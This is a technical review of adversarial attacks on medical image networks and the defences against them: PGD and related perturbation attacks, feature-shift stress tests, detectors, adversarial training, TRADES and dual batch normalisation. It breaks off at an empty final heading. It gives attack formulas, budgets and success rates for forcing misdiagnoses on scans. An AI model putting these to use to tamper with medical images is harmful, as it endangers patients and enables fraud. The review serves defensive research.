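# Making the vulnerable features of medical image networks robust: methods, evidence and the cost in diagnostic accuracy

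## Medical image features and how attacks move them

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns a diagnosis to a scan or a photograph of part of the body. Most recent ones are deep neural networks, long chains of simple numerical operations whose settings (the weights) come from training on labelled images, often many thousands of them. They grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, check chest X-rays for pneumonia, and classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. As with networks that classify everyday photographs, an attacker can change the network's answer by altering an image's pixels in deliberately chosen ways that are too small to see.

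In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), Ma, Niu and colleagues list insurance fraud, false reimbursement claims and disruption among the reasons someone might attack a medical scan. They concede that such attacks have very little effect on the diagnosis when a medical expert also reads the image, so the harm depends on how much a clinic relies on the software.

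### From pixels to a diagnosis

Ma and colleagues crop photographs of the retina to 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 150,528 numbers per image. Its first layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a map that shows where a local pattern occurs, such as an edge or a patch of a certain colour, and the numbers in these maps are the network's shallow features. The next layers run their filters over these maps. With each layer the filters cover a wider area of the image, until the deep features respond to patterns such as the course of a blood vessel or a scatter of small haemorrhages.

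A feature is a number, or a map of numbers, that a network computes from an image and uses to produce its output. A layer's features together form its representation. The encoder is the part of the network that turns the image into features, before the final layers that give a diagnosis. Ma and colleagues use ResNet-50, a common design about fifty layers deep. They start with a version already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and train it further on medical images.

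The last stage is simple enough to write down. Call the features of the penultimate layer z₁, z₂ and so on. For each possible diagnosis k, the final layer adds them up with fixed weights to give a class score, or logit:

lₖ = w₁ₖz₁ + w₂ₖz₂ + … + bₖ

The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ), and the network outputs the diagnosis with the highest probability. The retinal task of Ma and colleagues has two possible diagnoses: diabetic retinopathy of moderate grade or worse, and everything else. The pixels affect the diagnosis only through z, so an attacker who can move z far enough can change the diagnosis.

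### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an image that has been deliberately and slightly changed so that a network gives a wrong answer. The size of the change is usually limited by a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the most an attacker may change any pixel value. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 steps, so a budget of 1/255 (sometimes written 1/256) lets each value go up or down by one step, which no human eye will notice. But the attacker may change all 150,528 values at once and choose the direction for each.

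The standard way to choose is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π_ε [ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h(xₜ), y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, h is the network, y is the correct diagnosis, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓℓ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every value a small step α in that direction. Π_ε then returns any value more than ε from the original to that limit. The attack starts from a random point within ε of the original image. Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of size ε/10.

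Several other attacks are variations on this loop. The basic iterative method (BIM) leaves out the random start. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of full size ε. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) replaces the loss with the gap between class scores. An attacker who wants a particular wrong diagnosis flips the sign and lowers the loss for that diagnosis instead, though this is equivalent to the untargeted attack when there are only two possible diagnoses.

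An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights, which are needed to compute the gradient. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and must either estimate the gradient or build a substitute network, attack it, and rely on the altered image to fool the original too. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, Yao, He and colleagues (2023) tested an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights. They trained substitutes on the same data and attacked them with BIM at a budget of 4/256. The resulting images fooled the original ResNet-50 on 83.2% of retinal photographs and 85.8% of chest X-rays.

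White-box attacks need far smaller perturbations. The networks of Ma and colleagues had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images) of 91.0% on retinal photographs, 94.0% on chest X-rays and 87.6% on skin lesions. Under PGD at 1/255, their robust accuracy (accuracy on images attacked within a stated budget by a stated method) fell to 0%, 0% and 0.4%. FGSM, which takes a single step, reduced accuracy to 1.2% on the retinal images and 30.0% on the skin images. The chest X-ray network was weak even before the attacks. Its AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. Much of its 94% accuracy presumably came from an uneven mix of healthy and sick patients, so its collapse is less impressive than that of the retinal network, which had an AUC of 0.82.

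### The stress test

A wrong diagnosis shows only that the order of the class scores has changed, and a modest shift in the features may be enough for that. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) measured the movement of the features directly. They changed the goal of BIM from causing a wrong diagnosis to raising, or in a separate run lowering, the mean of all the features in one chosen layer as far as the budget allowed. They did this to a ResNet-50 for fundus photographs (pictures of the retina at the back of the eye) and to another for CIFAR-10, a research collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

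| ResNet-50 layer | Fundus, clean mean | Fundus, raised | Fundus, lowered | CIFAR-10, clean mean | CIFAR-10, raised | CIFAR-10, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.0475 | 0.0842 (+77%) | 0.0322 (−32%) | 0.0366 | 0.0432 (+18%) | 0.0312 (−15%) |
| 45 | 0.1910 | 0.7306 (+283%) | 0.0839 (−56%) | 0.1660 | 0.2030 (+22%) | 0.1360 (−18%) |
| 48 | 0.3750 | 2.0480 (+446%) | 0.0980 (−74%) | 0.1900 | 0.2640 (+39%) | 0.1480 (−22%) |

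In layer 48, the deepest of the three, the mean rose from 0.375 to 2.048 on fundus images, or about 446%, and from 0.190 to 0.264 on CIFAR-10, or about 39%. The possible rise in layer 36 was smaller, at 77% on fundus images and 18% on CIFAR-10, so depth matters in both networks but much more in the medical one. Yao and colleagues concluded that the features of medical images are much more vulnerable than those of natural images.

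The 2020 version gives the budget as 1/256, but the 2021 conference version, *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues), reports exactly the same figures at 8/256, and both cannot be right. The smaller budget is more likely, because the extended 2023 version repeats the exercise on more datasets at 1/256. *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) reports a further test at 4/256, which raised the penultimate mean on fundus images by 481%, from 0.425 to 2.471. That is only slightly more than 446%, which would make sense if the shift levels off as the budget grows, but the clean mean also differs, so the two runs are not strictly comparable and give only weak evidence about which budget is correct. The comparison between the fundus and CIFAR-10 networks still holds, because both faced the same budget in either case. It remains unclear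 whether one step of brightness is enough to produce such a shift or whether it takes eight.

### Image size and other rival explanations

The more serious worry is that fundus photographs differ from CIFAR-10 pictures in ways unrelated to medicine, most obviously in size. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. In the 2023 version, Yao and colleagues resize their fundus images to 256 × 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, 64 times as many.

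Larger inputs can be easier to attack because the attacker has more values to change. Suppose that near a given image some feature responds roughly linearly to the pixels, so that changing pixel j by δⱼ changes the feature by gⱼδⱼ. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε sets every δⱼ to +ε or −ε, matching the sign of gⱼ, and the feature moves by ε Σⱼ|gⱼ|. Each extra pixel adds a term to the sum, but the individual terms may shrink as the image grows, so the total need not rise in proportion. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for common designs, before any training, the sum of the absolute gradients of the loss grows as the square root of the number of inputs. If that rule carried over to trained networks and to layer means, which is far from certain, 64 times the inputs would mean eight times the vulnerability. The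 gap between 446% and 39% is a factor of about eleven, so on this very rough estimate, size alone could account for most of it.

Experiments that use the same pictures at different sizes also find that larger images are generally easier to attack. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on three collections (vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated pictures), each at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. Attacks became easier as the images grew. For the seed ResNet-50 trained on attacked images, the mean squared pixel change that was enough to fool it on 90% of images fell from 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at 400, less than a fifth as much. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) reports the same trend for dogs and churches from ImageNet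 at 64, 128 and 320 pixels. The intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways the pictures vary, stayed almost constant, so the larger images gave the attacker more inputs to change without adding much content. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports an exception for resized digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but very small images also did badly against every attack except CW.

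The CIFAR-10 comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of image type (medical or natural) from the effect of image size. In 2023, Yao and colleagues added chest X-rays to the medical images and ImageNet to the natural ones, and attacked with ten steps of BIM at 1/256. Medical features again moved more. This comparison is much fairer because ImageNet photographs are normally about as large as the medical images here. However, the result appears only as a chart, and the two kinds of network still differ in their tasks and numbers of classes.

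Ma and colleagues also compare images of equal size, and say that attacks on medical images need a perturbation below 1/255, while attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 often need more than 8/255. But their figure for natural images comes from earlier work on attacks that had to produce one chosen wrong class, while their own attacks succeed with any wrong class. Producing one chosen class out of a thousand is harder than producing the only other class out of two, so their eightfold ratio overstates the difference.

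Konz and Mazurowski (2024) ran the best-controlled comparison in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*. They resized every image to 224 × 224, reduced every task to two classes, and trained six networks on equal numbers of images (between 500 and 1,750) from seven radiology datasets and four natural ones. They then attacked the networks with FGSM at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and measured how much the loss rose. The medical networks were typically more vulnerable. However, FGSM is a weak attack, they measured loss rather than features, and enlarging a 32-pixel image to 224 pixels adds no detail. But the gap remained with image size, class count and training set size held equal, so medical features are probably easier to move than natural ones, though by a smaller margin than the fundus and CIFAR-10 figures suggest.

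Mean activation also has limits as a measure. Raw rises (1.673 against 0.074 in layer 48) are a poor way to compare two networks, because one can often double every feature in a layer and halve the weights applied to them without changing any diagnosis. Percentage rises avoid this problem, but they don't account for how much the features vary between healthy retinas, and an attacker's shift matters most when it exceeds that natural variation. An attack can also reverse a diagnosis without changing the mean, by raising some features and lowering others. The stress test therefore measures how movable a layer is, which should not be taken as a measure of how easily an attack can cause a misdiagnosis.

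Yao and colleagues trained a network to sort 1,486 three-dimensional CT scans of the brain by the cause of a haemorrhage, and attacked it with tiny budgets between 0.01/256 and 0.2/256. BIM succeeded more often on these volumes than on two-dimensional medical images, most visibly around 0.02/256. They attribute this to size, since a volume of 30 × 270 × 270 has about 2.19 million values, eleven times as many as their flat images. But the 3D network was a ResNet-18 and the 2D one a ResNet-50, the tasks differed, and the 3D network was trained on patches of 30 × 128 × 128, only two and a half times the size of a flat image. Their second experiment is more persuasive because it kept the scans and the task the same. Halving the resolution of the volumes along each axis, which cuts the number of values by a factor of eight, made the network markedly harder to fool. But shrinking a scan also blurs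 its fine detail, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of blurring from the effect of having fewer inputs.

### Why the push never changes direction

The stress test measures how far features can move. Yao and colleagues also give a short proof about the direction in which an ordinary attack moves them.

Suppose the network has two classes, 0 for healthy and 1 for diseased, and an attacker wants a healthy image to come out as diseased. The attack then lowers the loss J = −log p₁. Differentiating this loss through the softmax gives a simple rule for the class scores: the gradient on score lₖ is pₖ − yₖ, where y is 1 for the class the attacker wants and 0 for the other. That makes p₀ for the healthy score and p₁ − 1 for the diseased score. Penultimate feature zᵢ feeds into the healthy score with weight wᵢ₀ and into the diseased score with weight wᵢ₁, so by the chain rule

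∂J/∂zᵢ = p₀wᵢ₀ + (p₁ − 1)wᵢ₁

Since the two probabilities sum to one, p₀ equals 1 − p₁, and the expression collapses to

∂J/∂zᵢ = (1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

The weights are fixed once training ends and 1 − p₁ is always positive, so the gradient on each feature keeps the same sign throughout the attack. The ratios between the gradients on different features also stay the same, because 1 − p₁ multiplies all of them. Only the size of the gradients changes. For example, if a feature has wᵢ₀ = −0.2 and wᵢ₁ = 0.5, its gradient is −0.693 when the network gives disease a probability of 1% and −0.07 when that probability reaches 90%. The attack moves against the gradient, so it pushes this feature upwards in both cases.

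The theorem covers the gradient with respect to the features z, but an attacker can change only pixels. That gradient has to pass back through all the earlier layers, and the sign function and the budget then constrain the pixel changes, so the features may not move exactly as the gradient on z indicates. Yao and colleagues therefore checked how the features moved on fundus images. The features that rose most were those with the largest difference between wᵢ₁ and wᵢ₀, and the changes pointed in similar directions from one iteration of BIM to the next and from one attack method to another.

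The result is weaker with more than two classes. If the attacker targets class c, the gradient becomes Σₖ pₖ(wᵢₖ − wᵢ꜀), summed over the other classes, and the probabilities pₖ change as the attack proceeds. The sign is guaranteed to stay the same only for features whose weight towards c is at least as large as their weight towards every other class. Those features still move steadily in one direction, but the others may reverse.

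### Why ordinary attacks are easy to spot

The proof holds for any two-class network with a softmax output, not just medical ones. The part of the explanation specific to medical images comes from the stress test. When features move easily and every step of the attack pushes them in the same direction, they end up far from the values any real image would produce.

In the 2020 version, Yao and colleagues measured how far attacks move the features. They divided each penultimate feature by its largest value on any clean image, so a score above 1 meant the feature was higher than on any clean image. Attacked images produced much larger maxima than clean ones, and the excess grew with the perturbation budget. BIM kept raising the features even after the diagnosis had flipped, as expected from the formula, in which 1 − p₁ gets small but never reaches zero. CW stops once the target score leads by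 a set margin, and its features stopped growing past a budget of 4/256.

A defender can use this for detection, which leaves the diagnosis as it is and rejects images whose features look abnormal. Ma and colleagues trained several simple detectors on the features of clean and attacked images. One estimates how densely clean images of the same class cluster around a new image, and it separated attacked from clean images with an AUC above 0.99 for all four attacks on all three medical datasets. An off-the-shelf classifier applied to the raw deep features stayed above 0.98. They report that comparable detectors for natural images often score below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. On skin lesions, however, a detector that relies on distances to nearest neighbours reached only 0.65 against FGSM.

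When Ma and colleagues trained the deep-feature detector only on FGSM images, or only on PGD images, it detected the other three attacks with an AUC of 1.00 on every dataset. This would be expected if all of these attacks push the features in much the same direction.

Their own explanation is mostly visual. Deep features of natural images activate large parts of the feature map, which makes a small distortion hard to notice, while those of medical images are simple and cover a small region, so a distortion stands out. They also mapped the image regions that contributed most to each answer. On a photograph of a cat, the attack moved the emphasis from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. On medical images, it moved the emphasis from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the disease. This explanation is compatible with the fixed-direction theorem, though the maps show only a handful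 of examples and the theorem applies to every two-class network.

### Why medical features are fragile

Ma and colleagues suggest two causes of this fragility, the first of which is texture. They mapped how strongly the loss depends on each pixel and found that the sensitive regions in some medical images were much larger than in natural ones, perhaps because rich biological texture makes the network respond to areas that have little to do with the diagnosis. An attacker then has more places where a small change strongly affects the loss. The researchers call this a partial explanation, since many natural images also have complex textures.

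They put more weight on the networks. ResNet-50 was developed for large, varied collections of everyday photographs, and telling a diseased retina from a healthy one may not need such a complex network. As evidence, they cite how simple the intermediate features look on medical images and the shape of the loss around individual images. They moved an image step by step along two adversarial directions, up to 8/255 in each, and plotted the loss at every point. The surface was nearly flat around natural images but rose very steeply around medical ones, which means that a tiny step is enough to make the network's answer wrong. They argue that an oversized network on a simple task tends to produce such steep surfaces. Their plots show the steepness, but the link to network size is an inference, because they used ResNet-50 for every medical dataset and never compared it with a smaller network.

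Konz and Mazurowski locate the trouble in the task. They define the label sharpness of a dataset as the largest value, over pairs of images, of the difference in label divided by the distance between the images:

K = max |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖

Label sharpness (K) is high when two nearly identical images carry different labels. A small tumour can turn a healthy breast scan into a cancer case while most of the picture stays the same, whereas photos of a dog and a church differ almost everywhere. Label sharpness was typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the radiology datasets and about 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the natural image datasets. Across all the datasets, higher label sharpness went with greater damage from FGSM attacks, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.77 at a perturbation size of 1/255 and between 0.18 and 0.58 at 8/255, depending on the network. The authors also prove that a lower bound on the distance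 to the nearest adversarial example shrinks as 1/K. This means adversarial examples could be closer when K is high, but it doesn't prove that they are, and the authors warn that other differences between the datasets may contribute.

If the steepness comes from an oversized network, a smaller network or smoother training should remove it with little loss of diagnostic accuracy. If it comes from the disease, because a few pixels separate sick from healthy, a network that ignores small changes may also miss small lesions. Experiments have not yet settled which explanation is right, and both may be partly right.

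### From detection to hardening

The near-perfect detection scores were measured on attacks designed without considering the detector. Yao and colleagues later showed that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, could defeat a range of feature-based detectors.

In the 2023 version, Yao and colleagues call for defences that make the vulnerable features of medical images robust. Features that move easily are easier to attack, and adding a detector does not change how easily they move. This report uses "hardening" to mean changing a network, its training or its input processing so that small image changes move its features less. When a detector rejects a suspicious image, the clinic still has to decide what to do with the patient, whereas a hardened network is meant to give the right diagnosis despite the attack.

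Several theorists had argued that no classifier can be robust in spaces with very many dimensions, because almost every image must lie close to one that the classifier gets wrong. Their proofs assume that the images of each class spread fairly evenly through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption by fitting a box around each class and measuring how its volume changed with resolution. The volume shrank at least exponentially with the number of inputs, so real classes occupy tiny parts of the space and the proofs do not apply to them. This removes one argument against robust networks but does not show that they can exist, since a robust network also needs the classes to lie far enough apart, and nobody has a practical way to check that for real images.

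Researchers disagree about how to make features robust and whether the loss of diagnostic accuracy is acceptable. Some favour adversarial training, which retrains the whole network on attacked images that are regenerated as it learns. Others warn that non-robust features, which a tiny perturbation can turn towards the wrong class, often help prediction on ordinary images and may carry real diagnostic signal, a view reflected in the title of *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026). A more selective approach is to choose which features the network learns, keeping the stable ones and suppressing the rest. A fourth option is to leave the diagnostic network unchanged and protect it externally, for instance by compressing each image before it enters the network. Compression reduced the shifts when Yao and colleagues repeated the stress test layer by layer.

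## The case for retraining the whole network on attacked images

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images labelled with the correct diagnoses, so the network can lower its loss only by relying on features that the attack doesn't change. Supporters see it as the most direct way to fix fragile medical features, because it replaces them instead of protecting them. They accept that networks trained this way often do worse on ordinary images, but they blame poor training methods and a shortage of images, problems that can be reduced.

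The claim about features has good experimental support. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet with attacked images only. It classified 62.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 78.9% for an ordinary network. They then kept its filters and refitted only the normalisation layers, which rescale the features, on clean images. Accuracy rose to 73%, so nearly two thirds of the loss had come from the scaling. When they instead kept an ordinary network's filters and refitted the normalisation layers on attacked images, accuracy under attack was 0%. Rescaling can't make ordinary filters robust, so the training has to change the filters. However, they don't report accuracy under attack for the network that recovered to 73%, and the main medical study has a similar gap.

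### The min-max objective

Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out the standard version of adversarial training in 2017. It chooses the network's weights θ by solving

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ℓ(h_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The network h, the loss ℓ and the correct diagnosis y are the same as in the PGD formula. The attacker's change to the training image x is δ, and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value changes by more than the budget ε. The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause on one image within that budget. E averages these losses over the training data, and the outer minimization finds the weights that make the average as small as possible. Ordinary training has the same form without the inner maximum.

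Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice PGD approximates it. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) gives one version of the procedure. Each training step uses a batch of 64 images with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. For each image, PGD takes ten steps of size 0.0025, changing no pixel by more than 0.005, or about 1.3 of the 255 brightness increments between black and white. A pixel can reach this limit in two steps, and the other eight let it change direction as the gradient changes. The network then processes the clean and attacked batches, both labelled with the correct diagnoses, and the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the sum of the two losses.

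Training then computes new attacks for the next batch against the adjusted weights. Each update therefore needs ten extra gradient computations, so training takes roughly ten times as much computation. The min-max objective above uses only the attacked batch, but a common variation adds the clean loss.

### TRADES

The min-max objective has no separate term for clean images, so there is no direct way to say how much clean accuracy is worth. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the goal in two:

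min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ ℓ(h_θ(x), y) + λ · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} KL( h_θ(x) ‖ h_θ(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's probabilities for the clean image, pₖ, with those for the attacked image, qₖ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ). The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the network gives disease a probability of 90% on the clean scan, the divergence is 0.23 when the attack lowers that to 60% and 1.76 when it lowers it to 10%. The attacker in TRADES looks for the δ that makes the divergence as large as possible, and the weight λ sets how much the second term counts. This term doesn't involve the diagnosis y, so unlabelled scans can contribute to it.

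*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) shows how strongly λ affects both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with λ = 2.0 had a clean accuracy of 81.9% and a robust accuracy of 41.5% at a budget of 8/255. With λ = 0.2, clean accuracy rose to 91.5% but robust accuracy fell to 3.3%. An ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 95.1% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

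The budget used in training offers a similar choice. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training at 1/255 gave 93.1% accuracy on clean images and 86.8% on images attacked at 1/255, compared with 57.9% for the ordinary network on the attacked images. This training lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points. An attack at the same budget reduced the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' retinal network to 0%. The trade-off would hardly matter if medical networks behaved like the CIFAR-10 network, but CIFAR-10 images are tiny and their features are harder for an attack to shift.

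### Three medical datasets

Han and colleagues tested adversarial training on three kinds of scan. The largest dataset was 191,027 frontal chest X-rays from CheXpert. The second was 3,081 slices from 917 knee MRI scans, with three grades of ligament injury. The third was 6,691 small patches from 888 lung CT scans in Luna16, used for recognising malignant tumours. For each dataset they trained an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images.

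Han and colleagues found that plain adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC on the two small datasets. Other researchers have measured accuracy losses on MedMNIST, a collection of small standardised medical images. Han and colleagues saw a smaller drop in AUC on CheXpert, which fits the claim that the loss comes from a shortage of data. But the three datasets also differ in task and type of scan, so they retrained the networks on 1% and 10% of CheXpert (1,910 and 19,103 X-rays).

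The results support only part of the argument. With dual normalisation, the AUC rose for most diseases as the training set grew. But plain adversarial training, which uses a single normalisation, did about as well with 10% of the data as with all of it for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), oedema (fluid in the lungs) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The case for retraining therefore depends heavily on the change to the normalisation.

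### Batch normalisation and over-smoothing

Batch normalisation keeps the features of each layer on a common scale. For every feature map it computes

z′ = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that map's values, and γ and β are learned numbers that set the new spread and the new average. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. In use there may be only one patient's scan, so the layer relies on averages saved from training.

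Normalising clean and attacked images together works badly when their features are very different. In the stress test on fundus photographs, the attack raised the mean of layer 48 from 0.375 to 2.048. A batch with equal numbers of clean and attacked images would have a mean of about 1.21, which is far from both. That attack was designed to raise the mean, so the gap in ordinary adversarial training should be smaller. But Xie and Yuille also found that attacked ImageNet pictures had larger means and variances than clean ones. Their remedy, which Han and colleagues adopted, gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, with all the filters shared.

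Han and colleagues explain the lost accuracy by over-smoothing. For a small perturbation, the worst loss near an image is approximately

ℓ(x) + δ*·∇ₓℓ + ½ δ*ᵀHδ*

where δ* is the worst perturbation and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes from place to place. Ordinary training lowers only the first term. Adversarial training also lowers the other two, which flattens the loss around each image. The flattening protects against attack, but it also makes the network less sensitive to faint details that help to tell one diagnosis from another.

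They also found that, in the adversarially trained network with one set of normalisation layers, the first 35 layers (about 65% of the network) carried nearly the same information, as though the network had become shallower. The ordinary network's layers differed more from one another.

With two sets, the objective becomes

min E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ ℓ(θ′, γ; x, y) + max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ℓ(θ′, γ′; x + δ, y) ]

θ′ is the shared weights, γ is the normalisation settings for clean images, and γ′ is the settings for attacked images. The terms that flatten the loss involve θ′ and γ′ but not γ, so the clean path can stay sensitive to detail.

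*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) questions whether separate statistics are the reason this works. After correcting a flaw in an earlier visualisation, it finds that attacked images differ from clean ones no more than images with random noise of the same size do. It proposes instead that the network has two tasks, accuracy and robustness, and needs different settings for each.

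### Diagnostic accuracy with dual normalisation

The full comparison of the ordinary and dual-norm networks is in the preprint of *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2020).

| Task | AUC, ordinary | AUC, dual-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Lung CT: malignant tumour | 0.952 | 0.955 |
| Knee MRI: healthy ligament | 0.824 | 0.825 |
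| Knee MRI: partial injury | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| Knee MRI: complete rupture | 0.921 | 0.918 |
| X-ray: cardiomegaly | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| X-ray: oedema | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| X-ray: consolidation | 0.918 | 0.936 |
| X-ray: pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| X-ray: atelectasis | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| X-ray: pneumothorax | 0.865 | 0.791 |
| X-ray: effusion | 0.912 | 0.931 |

The CT and MRI results are almost identical. On X-rays, the dual-norm network was better at four conditions and worse at three, and the average AUC over the seven slipped only from 0.871 to 0.864. Han and colleagues found no significant difference anywhere. However, the CheXpert test set has only 202 scans, which is very few for the rarer conditions. The fall of 0.063 for pneumonia had a p-value of 0.35, so a clinically important loss could easily pass as chance. (The printed confidence intervals for the two pneumonia results don't overlap,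 which is hard to reconcile with that p-value.)

Pneumonia was the weakest result. Both networks caught every case at the chosen cut-offs, but the share of patients without pneumonia whom the network correctly cleared fell from 72.7% to 58.8%. Han and colleagues point out that only 2.4% of CheXpert images are positive for pneumonia. But they also counted uncertain labels as positive for most conditions, which apparently raises the pneumonia total to about 20,700 images. Consolidation had only about 13,000, and the dual-norm network did well on it. Uncertain labels may therefore explain the pneumonia result as well as the shortage of positive images does.

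The external test is better evidence of near-equal accuracy because it is much larger. Han and colleagues tested the CheXpert networks on 22,433 X-rays from ChestX-ray8, a collection from another institution. The dual-norm network beat the single-norm one and came close to the ordinary network overall, though it was slightly worse at cardiomegaly, oedema and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). They suggest it was worse at these because pixel brightness differs between the collections and because robust networks need more data to generalise.

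### The radiologists' ratings

Supporters also argue that robust features are closer to the ones doctors use. Han and colleagues tested this with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the loss. Six radiologists rated the maps for 100 images from each dataset. A score of 0 meant the highlighted areas had no connection with the disease, and 5 meant they pointed to it unambiguously.

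| Mean rating, out of 5 | Ordinary | Adversarial, single norm | Adversarial, dual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement over the ordinary network is large, and all six readers gave the dual-norm maps the highest average rating on every type of scan. Adding images with random noise to the training set doesn't explain this improvement. One radiologist gave average ratings of 1.14 and 1.35 to X-ray maps from networks trained with two levels of noise, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training.

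Even so, 2.69 falls between "doubtful" and "definite partial" correlation on the rating scale. According to the preprint's list of contributions, all six readers were among its authors. They worked independently, but they could probably have guessed which maps came from the ordinary network, because those look almost like noise. Han and colleagues leave open whether such maps improve diagnosis. The ratings do suggest that adversarial training changes what the network responds to, although a map of sensitive pixels gives little information about how well the network withstands an attack.

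### Choosing a path in the clinic

During training, each image is known to be clean or attacked, so dual normalisation can send it through the matching normalisation layers. A hospital doesn't know which scans have been attacked, so it has to choose one path for all of them. The benefit of dual normalisation therefore depends on whether either path is both accurate and robust.

Han and colleagues don't demonstrate that a single network can have both high accuracy and resistance to attack. They don't state in their methods which path produced the AUCs, and they report no AUC for the dual-norm network under attack in either the article or the preprint's tables. They plot an adversarially trained network that loses little accuracy under attack, but as far as the text shows, that network used the plain min-max objective and a single set of normalisation layers. The high accuracy and the resistance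 to attack therefore seem to come from different networks.

Several details suggest that the AUCs come from the clean path. Han and colleagues report in the preprint that raising the training budget from 0.001 to 0.04 made little difference to the dual-norm network's performance, as one would expect from a path that attacked images never enter. They also attribute the clean path's accuracy to a loss surface that stays steep, and attackers exploit that steepness. On the attacked path, the layers lose variety as they do in the single-norm network, which did worse on clean images.

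Xie and Yuille measured the two paths separately on ImageNet. Their attack allowed changes of 16 brightness steps and ran for 2,000 iterations.

| ResNet-152 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only, one norm | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Clean and attacked images, one shared norm | 78.0% | 20.9% |
| Dual norm, clean path | 79.3% | not given |
| Dual norm, attacked path | 64.4% | 38.3% |
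| Clean and attacked images, group norm | 67.5% | 39.0% |

The clean path matched an ordinary network's accuracy. The attacked path nearly matched the best robust accuracy but was 15 points less accurate on clean images. In the second row, adding clean images to the training set brought clean accuracy to 78.0% without separate normalisation. This raises a doubt about the medical comparison, because Han and colleagues' equation for training their single-norm network includes only attacked images, while a figure caption describes the network as trained on both kinds. If the equation is right, some of the accuracy they credit to dual normalisation may come from the clean images.

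*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) raises the same practical objection, that there is no way to tell which path a new image should take. A detector could choose the path, but an attacker would then try to fool the detector too, and adaptive attacks have already defeated many feature-based detectors. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) uses the second set of layers only during training, and afterwards sends all images through one path. Group normalisation, in the last row of the table, avoids the problem by computing its statistics within each image. It gave the best clean accuracy of the strongly robust networks, but that was still 11 points below an ordinary network.

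These figures may overstate the loss of accuracy in medical imaging. Sixteen brightness steps is about twelve times the limit Han and colleagues used in training, and sorting pictures into a thousand classes is much harder than recognising a few diseases. The attacked path might lose little accuracy on chest X-rays. Han and colleagues released their code and trained weights, so anyone could check by measuring the AUC of each path on clean and attacked scans.

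### A CT study with one path

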